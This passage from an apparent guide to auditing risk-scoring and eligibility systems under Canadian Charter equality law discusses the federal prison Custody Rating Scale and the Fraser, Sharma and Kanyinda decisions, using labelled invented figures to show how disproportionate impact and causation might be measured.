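| Security risk | Prior convictions; most severe outstanding charge; severity of current offence; sentence length; street stability; prior conditional releases; age at first federal admission | 0 to 63 | 134 or more |

A prisoner needs a low score on both subscales for a minimum rating, while a high score on either one is enough for maximum. Everyone else is rated medium. "Street stability", which concerns how settled a person's life was before prison, counts on both subscales, so if it means something different for someone from a remote reserve, the resulting error affects both scores.

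The medium band on institutional adjustment is also very narrow. A prisoner with a low security risk score is rated minimum at 85 points and maximum at 95. Only 283 of the 5,967 newly sentenced Indigenous men in the study fell within the band.

The scale does not make the final decision. A parole officer also assesses the prisoner's likely adjustment, escape risk and risk to the public, then recommends a security level. The head of the institution or a district director usually decides.

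### What the Auditor General found

The Auditor General of Canada's *Systemic Barriers* (2022) examined placements from April 2018 to December 2021. Indigenous people made up about 4 percent of Canadian adults and 27 percent of federal offenders. They were also more likely than white offenders to start their sentences in high security.

| New prisoners | Number | Minimum | Medium | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
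| White men | 6,831 | 36% | 58% | 6% |
| Indigenous men | 3,880 | 19% | 70% | 11% |
| Black men | 1,134 | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| White women | 549 | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Indigenous women | 462 | 26% | 66% | 8% |
| Black women | 50 | 74% | 26% | 0% |

A prisoner's first security placement affects much of their later time in custody, since those who start in minimum security are more likely to get parole by the time they are first eligible. Among prisoners who got parole, Indigenous prisoners waited about two months longer than others between becoming eligible and leaving custody.

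These figures alone don't show that the scale is biased, because the groups could differ in the risk they pose. But the service had not validated the scale since 2012 and had never validated it for Black prisoners. Its developers had built it from a sample of men more than 30 years before the audit. In 2014 the service considered a version with different weights for women but did not adopt it. The auditors also criticized the weight on age. Age has predictive value because young prisoners break more prison rules. But Indigenous and Black prisoners are younger on average when they arrive, so the weight on age raises their average ratings.

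Staff overrode the scale in 30 percent of assessments. When the scale recommended minimum security, they moved 46 percent of Indigenous men to a higher level, compared with 33 percent of non-Indigenous men. They did the same for 53 percent of Indigenous women and 27 percent of non-Indigenous women. When the scale recommended medium security, they moved 10 percent of Indigenous prisoners to a lower level, compared with 19 percent of non-Indigenous prisoners. Most overrides for Black prisoners lowered the security level.

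The law requires staff to consider an Indigenous prisoner's social history, such as the effects of dispossession and family trauma, and since 2019 has forbidden them to count it against the prisoner. Auditors read 20 files in which staff had raised an Indigenous prisoner's security level. In all 20 cases, staff had not considered whether a culturally appropriate or restorative option could reduce the risk, although the service's policy required them to. The Auditor General of Canada recommended an outside review of the scale and closer monitoring of overrides, and the service agreed.

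### What the validation studies found

The service's own researchers then published a series of studies of people admitted between April 2013 and March 2019. They counted a prediction as correct if the prisoner was involved in at least one recorded security or behavioural incident after staff applied the scale. McKendy, Woodard and Keown (2023), in *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Men Offenders*, give figures for all 23,007 newly sentenced men, so subtracting the figures for Indigenous men gives those for non-Indigenous men. Correctional Service of Canada's *Validation of the Custody Rating Scale for Black Men Offenders* was the first such study of Black men. The figures for women come from the service's *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Women Offenders* and *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Non-Indigenous Women Offenders*.

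| Share involved in an incident, by the scale's rating | Minimum | Medium | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous men (5,967) | 38.5% | 68.3% | 93.1% |
| Non-Indigenous men (17,040) | 34.6% | 61.9% | 89.4% |
| Black men (1,813) | 41% | 68% | 92% |
| Indigenous women | 55% | 74% | 91% |
| Non-Indigenous women | 40% | 63% | 91% |

In every group, higher ratings went with more incidents. The AUC was 0.700 for Indigenous men, 0.697 for Black men, and about 0.69 for non-Indigenous men, the last estimated from the counts. The scale therefore ranks Indigenous men about as well as it ranks others.

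That is a modest standard. Across pairs of one Indigenous man who had an incident and one who did not, the man with the incident had the higher rating in about 50 percent, the same rating in 41 percent, and the lower rating in 10 percent. McKendy and colleagues call an AUC of 0.60 "acceptable" and 0.70 "good", citing a textbook by Hosmer and Lemeshow, but in that book "acceptable" applies only to values from 0.7 to 0.8. For Indigenous men returning to prison after a failed release, the AUC was only 0.583, and it was almost the same for men in general.

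The service's best evidence comes from calibration, because at every risk level Indigenous men had more incidents than other men with the same rating. If the scale exaggerated their risk, they should have had fewer. Anyone bringing an equality claim like Ewert's against this scale would have to explain that result.

Several features of the label may explain this. The researchers counted victims of incidents as well as instigators, so a man assaulted by another prisoner can count as a successful prediction. They also counted incidents over the whole sentence, so people who stayed longer had more time to be involved in one. That probably inflates the figures for Indigenous prisoners, who get parole later. It may also make the scale look more accurate than it is, because sentence length is one of its items. Finally, the rating helps determine where a man is held, and a maximum-security prison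 may itself cause incidents. McKendy and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores the effect of the prison environment, but they argue that no measure of behaviour could be free of it.

A better test would count only the incidents a prisoner started, per month in custody, and compare prisoners with the same score who lived at the same security level. It would also use the full scores, since men rated medium can differ widely. The two reports on men test the overall rating and the subscales but not the individual items, so they can't show whether street stability or prior convictions mean the same thing for each group. They also treat First Nations, Inuit and Métis men as one group, which leaves one of Rowe's questions unanswered for a Métis prisoner like Ewert.

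Even if the calibration result holds up, the scale's error rates differ between the two groups. Among men with no recorded incident, the scale rated 63 percent of Indigenous men and 47 percent of non-Indigenous men medium or maximum security. This gap in false positives is a known effect of unequal base rates.

### The service's defence, and the dispute since the audit

The prison service defends the scale as a way to make staff across the country consider the same facts about every prisoner, with professional judgment as a supplement. This is a reasonable argument, because officials deciding without the scale would have biases of their own. In the audit, staff who departed from the scale's minimum rating widened the gap between Indigenous and other prisoners.

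The service also defends its overrides. According to openparliament.ca, Commissioner Anne Kelly told members of Parliament that the final level matches the scale's rating 75 percent of the time, and that staff move Black prisoners down in 16 percent of cases and up in 9 percent. The 2013–2019 data show a similar pattern for Indigenous men, with staff moving 16 percent down and 8 percent up. These figures seem to contradict the audit, but the periods differ, and so do the scale's initial ratings. The scale rated 21 percent of Indigenous men maximum, compared with 13 percent of non-Indigenous men, so staff had many more chances to move Indigenous men down from maximum. Staff could do so often and still be unusually reluctant to leave an Indigenous man in minimum security. An auditor should therefore report overrides separately for each starting level.

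It is hard to say whether the upward moves were warranted. McKendy and colleagues found that 50 percent of the Indigenous men whom staff raised from minimum to medium had an incident, compared with 31 percent of those who stayed in minimum and 71 percent of those whom both the scale and staff placed in medium. The service sees results like these as supporting professional judgment. But half of the men whom staff moved up had no incident, and for some of the others, the move itself may have contributed to the incident.

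The 2023 studies addressed part of the audit's criticism by giving the service recent figures for the scale and its first for Black men, but they do not supply the missing research on the five tools in *Ewert*. In 2022 the service was developing an Indigenous-informed risk assessment process with universities and Indigenous peoples. Correctional Service of Canada's briefing, *Appearance before the Senate Standing Committee on National Security, Defence and Veterans* (2025), still listed security classification and the over-representation of Indigenous and Black prisoners among its "hot issues".

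A class action in the Federal Court, filed on behalf of tens of thousands of prisoners, alleges systemic bias in the scale's security ratings, according to Indigenous Watchdog's summary of a *Globe and Mail* report. A year earlier, the newspaper's investigation had found that the scale gave racialized and female prisoners harsher ratings than they would otherwise have received. The government can now answer with the validation studies, which it lacked in *Ewert*, but the plaintiffs would have good reason to ask who started the incidents.

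## Showing that the system creates or adds to a disproportionate impact

At step one of the section 15 test, a claimant who challenges a rule that names no protected group has to show that the rule affects such a group disproportionately. Ewert lost his equality claim because he could prove a risk of harm to Indigenous prisoners but not the harm itself. By this stage an auditor will usually have measured several gaps between groups, and next has to work out which of them matter in law and how much of each comes from the system.

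### How often these claims succeed

Courts have accepted since *Andrews* that a neutral law can discriminate, but claimants have rarely proved that one does. In *Adverse Impact* (2015), Watson Hamilton and Koshan counted 66 section 15 cases at the Supreme Court of Canada. Only eight involved adverse impact, and two of those succeeded: *Eldridge* and *Vriend v. Alberta* (1998), which concerned a provincial human rights statute that left out sexual orientation. Paradis, Watson Hamilton and colleagues report in *Fraser v Canada (AG)* (2021) that at least five more claims failed over the next 22 years, before a claim by police officers became the third to succeed, in 2020.

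The numbers are small and depend on how one classifies the cases. Chief Justice Wagner has since cited *Vriend* as an example of direct discrimination, reasoning that leaving a group off a closed list excludes it as plainly as naming it would. Without *Vriend*, the 2015 count falls to one success in seven.

Watson Hamilton and Koshan blame several features of the case law, including heavy demands for evidence of causation and a tendency to treat a disadvantage as the claimant's own choice. Following the legal scholar Dianne Pothier, they also distinguish neutral rules that shut out every member of a group or subgroup from those that affect only some members. An online form that doesn't work with screen readers, for example, shuts out all the blind applicants who depend on them. A hiring tool that marks down career breaks affects only some women, but it rejects more women than men. The link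 to a protected ground is much harder to see in the hiring case, and most disputes about scoring tools are likely to be of that kind.

### *Fraser* and the two kinds of evidence

*Fraser v. Canada (Attorney General)*, decided by the Supreme Court of Canada in 2020, concerned three officers of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the federal police force. Joanne Fraser, Allison Pilgrim and Colleen Fox had children in the 1990s and found it hard to combine childcare with full-time work. The force would not let them work part-time, so Fox retired and the other two took more unpaid leave. In December 1997 the force began to let two or three officers split one full-time position, and all three women came back to work on those terms.

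In *Fraser v. Canada (A.G.)*, the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund (LEAF), an advocacy group that intervened in the case, explains that officers who job-shared could not "buy back" pension contributions for the hours they did not work. Officers on unpaid leave could, so an officer who stayed home could restore her full pension while one who worked half the week could not.

The pension rule applied to every job-sharer and did not mention sex. By six to three, the Court held that it had a disproportionate impact on women. Justice Abella, who wrote for the majority, described two kinds of evidence that help at step one:

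- evidence about the group's situation, such as the barriers its members face
- evidence about the results the rule has produced in practice

The officers had both kinds of evidence. They could show that women do more of the childcare and that this affects their working lives, and that most job-sharers were women with children.

Ideally, a claimant brings both statistics and evidence about the group's circumstances. Statistics alone may reflect chance or an unrepresentative sample, and a general account of a group's hardships may have little to do with the rule in question. In a human rights case about forest firefighters, 65 to 70 percent of men but only 35 percent of women passed a new aerobic test on their first attempts. Physiological evidence explained the gap and showed that training would not close it for most women.

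Neither kind of evidence is mandatory. The government often knows far more than the claimant about how its program works, so a strict requirement for statistics would defeat claimants who have no access to them. Some effects are also too obvious to need a study. A claimant who has statistics need not explain why the rule causes the disparity they show. An auditor can likewise show what a model does to a group without tracing the variables responsible, which helps when the model is too complex or too secret to inspect.

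Abella also declined to fix a minimum level of disparity. One difficulty with a fixed level is that it can miss a disparity when the harm is rare, as the four-fifths test usually does. In a hypothetical police force of 8,000 men and 2,000 women, 8 men and 192 women share jobs. The pension rule affects 9.6 percent of the women and 0.1 percent of the men, so a woman is 96 times as likely as a man to lose pension credit. But 90.4 percent of the women and 99.9 percent of the men keep their full pensions. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.90, so the rule passes the four-fifths test.

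The dissenters did not dispute that job-sharers were mostly women. Justices Brown and Rowe saw job-sharing as an attempt to accommodate parents, and thought a program does not discriminate merely because it fails to remove a disadvantage. Justice Côté thought the rule distinguished between people with and without caregiving duties, not between women and men. According to Fay Faraday's essay in the collection by Paradis and colleagues, the dissenters treated job-sharing as an individual economic choice and so missed what pushes women towards it. An employer whose software penalizes career breaks might similarly argue that applicants chose to take them.

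### Choosing the comparison group after *Withler*

The disparity in the invented force appears only when one compares all the women with all the men. A defender of the rule would naturally compare only the 200 people who share jobs, and would find no difference between the men and women among them, since all 200 lose the same right.

Courts used to make claimants name a comparison group that matched them in every relevant respect except the protected ground, and a claim could fail because the claimant had picked the wrong group. The Supreme Court of Canada dropped that requirement in *Withler v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2011), although the claimants in that case lost. They were widows whose death benefits the federal government had reduced because of their husbands' ages.

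Comparison is still necessary after this change because, as the majority pointed out in *Sharma*, the next major case, an impact can only be disproportionate relative to something else. An auditor still has to choose whom to compare, and statistical controls can reintroduce the old matching requirement unnoticed. Suppose a hiring tool rejects everyone with a career break of more than a year. If the auditor compares only men and women without such a break, the selection rates may be equal because the comparison leaves out the people the rule affects. It is safer to start with everyone the system could affect, then add controls one at a time and give a reason for each.

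### *Sharma* and the words "created or contributed to"

In 2015 Cheyenne Sharma, a 20-year-old Ojibwa woman and member of the Saugeen First Nation, landed in Toronto with almost two kilograms of cocaine in her suitcase. She was a single mother with no criminal record and was two months behind on her rent. Her partner had promised her $20,000. She pleaded guilty and asked for a conditional sentence, which an offender serves in the community under strict surveillance.

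The judge could not give Sharma a conditional sentence because Parliament had made them unavailable in 2012 for certain serious offences, including any with a maximum penalty of 14 years or life. Another section of the Criminal Code requires judges to consider alternatives to prison, "with particular attention to the circumstances of Aboriginal offenders". Sharma argued, and Ontario's Court of Appeal agreed, that the 2012 amendments undercut this requirement and discriminated against Indigenous offenders.

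The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sharma* (2022) reversed that ruling by five to four. Justices Brown and Rowe, who had dissented in *Fraser*, wrote for the majority. They held that a claimant must show that the law "created or contributed to" the disproportionate impact. The law need not be the only cause or the main one, and a court may infer the link. But Sharma had offered no statistics showing that the amendments increased the imprisonment of Indigenous offenders relative to others. The majority called the crisis of Indigenous incarceration "undeniable". As the Asper Centre, a constitutional law centre at the University of Toronto, explains, they still held that historic or systemic disadvantage could not by itself show what effect these provisions had.

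One can express that separation as a difference between two gaps:

contribution = (a₁ − b₁) − (a₀ − b₀)

Here a₁ and b₁ are the rates at which groups A and B suffer some harm under the challenged rule, and a₀ and b₀ are the rates without it. The second bracket is the gap that would exist even without the rule.

An invented example shows why the missing data mattered. Suppose the amendments send to jail every offender who would otherwise have qualified for a conditional sentence. If judges had previously jailed 60 percent of the Indigenous offenders in this group and 70 percent of the others, the amendments' contribution is (100 − 100) − (60 − 70), or 10 percentage points against Indigenous offenders. If judges had jailed 80 percent of the Indigenous offenders and 70 percent of the others, the contribution is minus 10 points, because the amendments closed an existing gap. Nobody could tell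 which case was closer to the truth without knowing how judges had used conditional sentences before the amendments.

The formula can also miss harm. In the second set of figures, the amendments would have closed the gap by taking a community sentence away from 200 Indigenous offenders and 300 others, which helps nobody. Parliament had told judges to look for alternatives to prison, particularly for Indigenous offenders, and then removed one of those alternatives. Justice Karakatsanis, writing for the four dissenters, thought a court could reasonably infer a disproportionate impact from this design alone, without statistics. The same reasoning could apply to a tool that stops officials from making exceptions, if those exceptions existed largely to help a disadvantaged group.

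### *Kanyinda* and equal refusals

Bijou Kanyinda arrived in Quebec from the Democratic Republic of the Congo in October 2018 with three young children and claimed refugee protection. She obtained a work permit and asked three daycare centres for subsidized places. All three refused, because the eight categories of eligible parents in the province's regulation did not include people still waiting for a decision on a refugee claim. She did not receive her decision until January 2021. In 2020, an unsubsidized place cost an average of $38.00 a day and a subsidized one $8.35, although a tax credit narrowed the difference.

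The regulation excluded both fathers and mothers. A judge of the Quebec Superior Court dismissed her claim of sex discrimination because no evidence showed what share of the extra cost men and women would each bear. The Court of Appeal disagreed with the judge, and the Supreme Court of Canada did too in March 2026.

The main evidence was a report by an expert witness, Jill Hanley, who drew on existing research, interviews and a survey of refugee claimants. Earlier studies agreed that affordable daycare helps women work, and that mothers usually stay home when couples can't afford it. Only a fifth of the claimants surveyed had family in the Montreal region who might help. Among claimants with children under six, everyone who said a lack of daycare kept them from working was a woman.

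An audit of the decisions would have found nothing wrong. The approval rate was zero for both women and men, so demographic parity held exactly, and the four-fifths ratio would have been undefined (zero divided by zero). If the label records who was eligible under the regulation, no refugee claimant was wrongly refused or approved, and software that applied the regulation would have made no errors.

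The disparity appears only in what happened after the refusal. The following figures are invented.

| Refugee claimants with young children | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Refused a subsidy | 100% | 100% |
| Would have a job with subsidized daycare | 60% | 75% |
| Have a job without it | 35% | 72% |
| Loss of employment | 25 points | 3 points |

Men are ahead of women by 37 points without subsidized daycare and would be ahead by 15 with it. By the formula above, the exclusion contributes 37 − 15, or 22 points. The other 15 points come from inequality that would exist even if Quebec subsidized daycare for everyone.

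Real figures would be harder to obtain, because nobody can observe the same parents with and without a subsidy at the same time. An auditor could follow claimants before and after they become eligible, but their French may improve over that period, which would help them find work whatever daycare costs. Comparing the change for women with the change for men removes influences that affect both equally, though not those that affect only mothers. An auditor could also use the Court's ruling, which made all refugee claimants living in Quebec eligible at once. Eligibility does not guarantee a daycare place, so the auditor should also record who got one.

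Automated systems can produce the same pattern. A scheduling program might give every warehouse worker the same number of shifts and the same one day's notice, but a single mother who can't find childcare in a day may have to give up the job.

### How the judges divided on causation

Quebec argued that Kanyinda had confused the effects of the regulation with women's long-standing difficulties in the labour market. Karakatsanis, now writing for a majority of six, replied that the two interacted. Women already did more of the childcare, and without affordable daycare, that burden became a barrier to employment. The exclusion was therefore a cause of the harm, and it did not have to be the only one.

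Justice Rowe agreed that the regulation discriminated on the basis of sex, but he wanted courts to take causation seriously, particularly when a claimant challenges the limits of a program that helps people. He was persuaded by interviews in which several mothers said they could not work because they could not afford daycare, a reason no man gave. Although he had co-written the *Sharma* majority, he accepted this qualitative evidence of a causal link. He disagreed with Karakatsanis about where to consider intersecting forms of disadvantage, which he would leave to step two.

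Chief Justice Wagner would have recognized refugee claimant status as an analogous ground. The regulation's closed list would then draw a direct distinction, and nobody would have to prove that it affected women more than men. Auditors should therefore read the eligibility rules before running any statistics, since the rules may exclude a protected group outright.

Justice Côté, the only dissenter, thought the regulation distinguished between groups of women according to their immigration status, which she did not accept as a protected ground. She wrote that Kanyinda had to compare women claimants with men claimants to show sex discrimination. The evidence did not allow that comparison because the survey was small and its results did not give the sex of the respondents in each category. In her view, Quebec had left an existing inequality "untouched" and had neither created nor worsened it.

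Her statistical objection has some merit. Suppose that the survey reached only five fathers of young children, and that a lack of daycare kept one father in five from working. The chance that none of the five would mention it is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. With 50 fathers, the chance would be practically zero. Every parent who gave this answer was a woman, but we can't properly compare women with men without knowing how many men could have given it. Still, Kanyinda did not rely on the survey alone, and Quebec did not contradict Hanley's findings. An auditor who runs a similar survey should recruit enough fathers and publish the number of mothers and fathers surveyed.

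The rest of the disagreement is about the baseline. Women claimants are no worse off under the regulation than they would be if Quebec had no daycare program, which supports Côté's view that the province left things as they were. But the exclusion leaves them with less work than they would have under a program that included them. The majority's reasoning fits this second comparison, as does the Court's reasoning in *Eldridge*, where the province had also argued that the disadvantage existed before its program.

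### Did *Sharma* raise the bar?

Many equality advocates thought it did. On the day of the decision, LEAF (2022) warned that it would make future equality claims more difficult. Watson Hamilton and Koshan (2024), in *Sharma*, question whether the majority's "clarifications" of the test, including the one on causation, were merely clarifications. The dissenting judges had been blunter, and their criticism supplied the title of York University's *Unsolicited, unnecessary, and contrary to stare decisis*, a commentary on the case. (*Stare decisis* is the principle that courts follow precedent.)

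Defenders of a firm causation rule worry that section 15 would otherwise have no clear limit. Ontario's attorney general argued in *Kanyinda* that poorer and more vulnerable people rely most on public services, so almost any limit on a service will affect them more. If that were enough, governments might have to justify nearly every eligibility rule in court. Rowe shared the concern and wrote that "to govern is to choose". Côté added that governments might start fewer programs if they had to include everyone from the beginning. In *Supreme Court of Canada Rules that Excluding Refugee Claimants from Subsidized Childcare*, St-Hilaire (2026), who studies how equality law applies to algorithmic discrimination, welcomes the majority's decision but credits Côté with more respect for what Quebec's program has done for gender equality.

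In *Kanyinda*, governments and civil liberties groups both argued that *Sharma* had changed the test. A majority of the Supreme Court of Canada disagreed. It said the judges in *Sharma* had differed over whether the evidence was sufficient, and that the burden at step one must still not be too hard to meet. This is now the leading interpretation, though it comes from a judge who dissented in *Sharma*. The two cases are easier to reconcile on their evidence than in their tone, because Kanyinda had an expert report on how the exclusion affected mothers, while Sharma had no comparable evidence about the amendments.

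An auditor should still plan for a sceptical court. The majority in *Sharma* said that judges should scrutinize scientific evidence of causation and admit novel methods only if they have a reliable foundation. A simple comparison that a judge can check may be more useful than a causal model too complex for anyone but its author to understand.

### Turning *Sharma* into an audit calculation

Suppose officers at an agency used to choose which benefit files to investigate. They flagged 30 percent of people in group A, a group defined by a protected ground, and 15 percent of people in group B. The agency then brings in a tool that flags 32 percent of group A and 15 percent of group B. These figures are invented, as is the alternative model in the last row of the table.

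| Baseline | Group A flagged | Group B flagged | Baseline gap | Gap with the tool | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' decisions before the tool | 30% | 15% | 15 points | 17 points | 2 points |
| No screening at all | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 17 points | 17 points |
| Best available model | 24% | 14% | 10 points | 17 points | 7 points |

The same tool adds 2, 17 or 7 percentage points, depending on the alternative it is compared with. That range amounts to between 20 and 170 people for every 1,000 screened in group A.

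The agency will prefer the officers as a baseline, and a person under investigation may prefer no screening. The three Supreme Court cases suggest choosing the baseline by removing the part of the scheme that the claimant objects to and leaving the rest. Fraser and her colleagues objected to the limit on buying back pension credit, so the baseline is the pension plan without that limit. Sharma objected to the 2012 amendments, so the baseline is the Criminal Code without them. If someone objects to replacing officers with software, the baseline is the officers. If they object to a particular variable, it is the tool rerun without that variable. If they object to screening altogether, it is no screening.

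The best available model is a less suitable comparator at step one. Comparing the tool with a better model shows that the agency could have avoided 7 points of the gap, but that is relevant mainly to whether the agency can justify its choice.

A contribution of 2 points may also be noise. If the auditor compares 1,000 people from each group before the change with 1,000 others from each group afterwards, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −3 to 7 points. The auditor would need roughly 6,600 people from each group in each period for the interval to just exclude zero. The caseload may also have changed between the two periods. Running the tool on files that officers have already decided reduces both problems, because the comparison then covers the same people. This test does not show how officers will respond to the tool's flags, so the auditor should check the final decisions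 again once the tool is in use.

### If the gap stays at 15 points

If the tool flags 30 percent and 15 percent, as the officers did, the agency could cite *Sharma* and argue that the tool has contributed nothing to the disproportionate impact. That is correct against the officers' baseline, and it would be a good answer to a complaint that automation worsened the impact.

This answer is much weaker against a complaint about the screening itself. In *Sharma*, the majority separated the effect of a law from disadvantage with other sources, such as the history behind Indigenous incarceration. The agency's own staff produced the officers' 15-point gap, so it does not come from another source in that sense. If their screening had a disproportionate impact, having software reproduce it does not remove that impact. The majority also noted that a legislature is not bound to its current policies.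 By the same logic, the old process has no special status as a standard of fairness.

The agency might reply that people in group A have more overpayments, but an impact can be disproportionate even when there is a reason for it. The pension rule in *Fraser* affected women more because more women shared jobs. Higher overpayment rates may matter a great deal when the agency tries to justify its screening. The claimant may also have a harder time at step two, since the majority in *Sharma* said that a law leaving a group's situation unaffected is not enough to meet that step.

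A group's average rate can also stay the same while the rates for some of its members change. Suppose half of group A are women, and the officers flagged 30 percent of the women and 30 percent of the men. If the tool flags 40 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men, the rate for the whole group is still 30 percent. The women have a new complaint, and under *Kanyinda* it does not matter that the tool flags other members of their group less often.

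Software also makes it easy to screen many more people. Suppose groups A and B each have 20,000 members. Officers had time to check 1,000 files a year from each group, and they flagged 300 people in group A and 150 in group B. The tool checks everyone and flags 6,000 and 3,000. Among the files screened, the gap between the groups' flag rates is 15 percentage points in both periods. As a share of each whole group, the gap rose from 0.75 points (1.5 percent against 0.75 percent) to 15 points. An auditor who divides only by the number of files screened would report no change, although 5,700 more people in group A and 2,850 more in group B now face an investigation each year.

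## Judging whether the impact worsens a group's disadvantage

A rule can affect a protected group disproportionately without discriminating against it. In *Weatherall v. Canada* (1993), a male prisoner objected that female guards could frisk men while male guards could not frisk women. The policy distinguished by sex, but the Supreme Court of Canada rejected his claim. Women do not commit violence against men on a scale comparable to men's violence against women, so a search by a guard of the opposite sex affects women differently and often more severely. An auditor who required equal rates of cross-sex searches would have overlooked this difference and recommended that male guards frisk women.

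The Department of Justice Canada lists *Weatherall* among the cases that governments won by justifying a discriminatory rule. In *Kanyinda*, however, the Supreme Court of Canada used the case to illustrate step two, where the claimant must prove that a distinction reinforces, perpetuates or exacerbates disadvantage.

### From dignity to disadvantage

That wording is fairly recent. The Court set out its first formal test in *Law v. Canada* (1999), in which Nancy Law, a young widow, unsuccessfully challenged limits on survivor benefits for spouses under 35. Mason and Butler explain that the test required claimants to prove an impairment of their human dignity. Judges considered the group's existing disadvantage, how well the rule fitted the group's real circumstances, whether the rule helped people who were worse off, and how important the affected interest was.

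In *R. v. Kapp* (2008), the Supreme Court of Canada acknowledged that dignity had not worked well as a legal test. It asked instead whether a distinction perpetuated prejudice or stereotypes, but decided in 2013 that claimants did not have to prove either. In a 2015 judgment, it referred to "arbitrary disadvantage". In *Fraser* (2020), the Court adopted the present wording and held that claimants need not show that a distinction is arbitrary.

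These changes make the test much easier to apply to software. A model has no prejudices, and a person who never learns of a score can hardly feel insulted by it. Scoring people based on the records of others like them is closer to stereotyping, but proving that would require examining how the model reached its predictions. Under the current test, a claimant can focus on how the decisions affected people.

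Judges still disagree about how much of the surrounding scheme to consider. In *R. v. C.P.* (2021), young offenders lacked an automatic right of appeal that adults had. Chief Justice Wagner, writing for four judges, found no discrimination because the youth system balanced extra procedural protections against the need for quick decisions. The *Sharma* majority agreed that legislative context matters and counted a law's policy goals as part of it. The *Kanyinda* majority also accepted that context matters, but warned against using it to excuse a harmful effect before the government has justified that effect. An auditor can therefore count a fast appeal process as reducing the harm of a wrongful flag, but should consider the agency's wish to save money only at the justification stage.

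### Evidence an auditor could gather

At step two, courts consider economic, social, psychological, physical and political harms in light of the disadvantages the group already faces. They require no minimum severity. Once a court has found that a group is disadvantaged, later claimants can rely on that finding, so an auditor need not prove again that women or Indigenous people have faced discrimination. The Department of Justice Canada adds that claimants do not strictly have to prove historical discrimination, so newer forms of disadvantage can also count.

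To weigh the interest at stake, an auditor should measure what people must pay at the time as well as what they lose in the end. In *Kanyinda*, Justice Côté noted that for a single parent with one child and an income of $27,500, a tax credit reduced the price of unsubsidized daycare from $38.00 a day to $9.66, only $1.31 more than a subsidized place. She argued that so small a difference could not perpetuate economic disadvantage. Chief Justice Wagner replied that refugee claimants could not get the credit in advance. For 20 days of care a month, that parent would have to pay $760, about a third of her gross monthly income, and wait to get most of it back.

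Follow-on effects take longer to appear. The expert report in *Kanyinda* described mothers losing skills, developing gaps in their work records, saving less and giving up training. Staying at home also made it harder to learn French. Justice Rowe noted that claimants faced a projected 24-month wait for a decision during their first years in Canada. An agency could look for similar effects by checking how many people had fallen behind on rent or lost a job within six months of a wrongful suspension of benefits.

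Accounts from the people affected can explain effects that are only partly visible in records. One refugee claimant told researchers that she was "used to working hard" and disliked depending on welfare, but had no family or daycare. Interviewers still have to separate what people fear from what has happened. The expert report mentioned a concern that relying on welfare would feed a stereotype of refugee claimants as exploiting the system, and Côté objected that this concern did not prove the stereotype existed.

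### The same gap with opposite answers

Suppose a government runs two screening tools, each with the same results for 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B.

| | Income-support tool | Investment-income tool |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in group A | 300 | 300 |
| Flagged in group B | 150 | 150 |
| Flags that prove correct | 60% in both groups | 60% in both groups |
| Group A | Women | Men |
| Group B | Men | Women |
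| Result of a flag | Payments stop for 30 days | A letter asks for a bank statement |

An auditor who saw only the first three rows could not tell the tools apart. If the government's screening produced the gap, both tools create a distinction based on sex at step one. At step two, a woman wrongly flagged by the first tool loses a month's income, and evidence that women already have less saved and do more unpaid care would help her show that this loss deepens an existing disadvantage. A man flagged by the second tool spends a few minutes finding a document, and he would struggle to show that the letter worsens any disadvantage men face because they are men.

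The answer would be less clear if the income-support tool flagged men twice as often as women. Losing a month's income would harm the men just as much, but they would find it harder to connect the loss to a disadvantage they face as men. Indigenous men might have a stronger claim, which the auditor could miss without examining them separately.

### Which groups count

The Supreme Court of Canada has declined to treat province of residence, occupational status, or "substance orientation", such as a preference for marijuana, as analogous grounds. Lower courts that refused to add poverty reasoned that economic condition, unlike the listed characteristics, is not immutable.

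*Falkiner v. Ontario* (2002) is a partial exception. Ontario's Court of Appeal accepted "receipt of social assistance" as an analogous ground where it intersected with sex and marital status. That could help someone who objects that a government screens welfare recipients more aggressively than taxpayers, but it would not help explain a gap between two neighbourhoods within the welfare caseload, because everyone being compared receives assistance.

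The judges in *Kanyinda* disagreed about how to recognize new grounds of discrimination. Côté, with Rowe's agreement, would keep immutability central, and gave low income as an example of a vulnerability that people may escape. Wagner would also weigh stereotyping, historical disadvantage, marginalization and whether legislators already treat the ground as discriminatory. Campbell (2026), in *A Bright Future for Canadian Equality Law?*, welcomes Wagner's approach as a way to move beyond a rigid test. That approach might give poverty a better chance of being recognized as a ground, but no other judge joined Wagner's reasons, and the majority did not decide the issue.

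### Proxies and groups without a name

A model that sorts people by postal code may still fall under section 15 if the postal code works as a proxy for a protected ground. Suppose an agency has 10,000 benefit recipients, 2,000 of whom belong to a racial minority, and its model sends all 1,000 recipients in one district for investigation.

If a model selects 1,000 of 10,000 recipients for investigation, its racial impact depends on who those 1,000 people are. If 2,000 of the recipients belong to a racial minority and 700 of them are selected, the model selects 35 percent of minority recipients and 3.75 percent of the others (300 of 8,000). The claimant can bring a race claim even though the model never uses race. If only 200 minority recipients are selected, the model selects 10 percent of each group, so there is no racial disparity, although the same number of people face the same investigation.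 If the people selected have nothing in common except living in a poor neighbourhood, section 15 probably does not protect them.

An auditor can examine credit history in the same way. A short credit record is common among recent immigrants and young adults, so penalizing it may disadvantage people by citizenship, national origin or age. A record of missed payments, however, may mainly reflect low income. The auditor therefore has to test the effects of each credit history variable separately.

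Clustering software can group people using hundreds of details, from shopping times to phone settings, and nobody may be able to say what the members of a cluster have in common. If a lender refuses a cluster of 1,000 people, and the share of women in it is far higher than in the applicant pool, the auditor can treat the cluster as a possible proxy for sex without working out why, because Charter claimants do not have to explain the cause of a disparity.

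If the cluster matches the pool on every protected ground, its members are a new kind of group. Immutability does not help them, since they may land in different clusters when the developer retrains the model. Wagner's broader test might not help either, because people who do not know they belong to a group have no shared history of stigma. Their treatment may be arbitrary and costly, and an auditor should report it, but it is not discrimination under section 15 as courts now apply it. (A private lender would answer to a human rights code instead, which also requires a protected characteristic.)

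*Kanyinda* offers an approach between these two cases, since the majority relied on the harm to women without protecting refugee claimants as such. Similarly, a model might refuse every member of an unprotected cluster but hurt the disabled members most. The remedy in *Kanyinda* opened the program to fathers as well as mothers, which led Côté to complain that sex had become a pretext for protecting refugee claimants. On the majority's approach, a claim based on one protected ground can help everyone the rule excludes.

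### Overlapping grounds and very small groups

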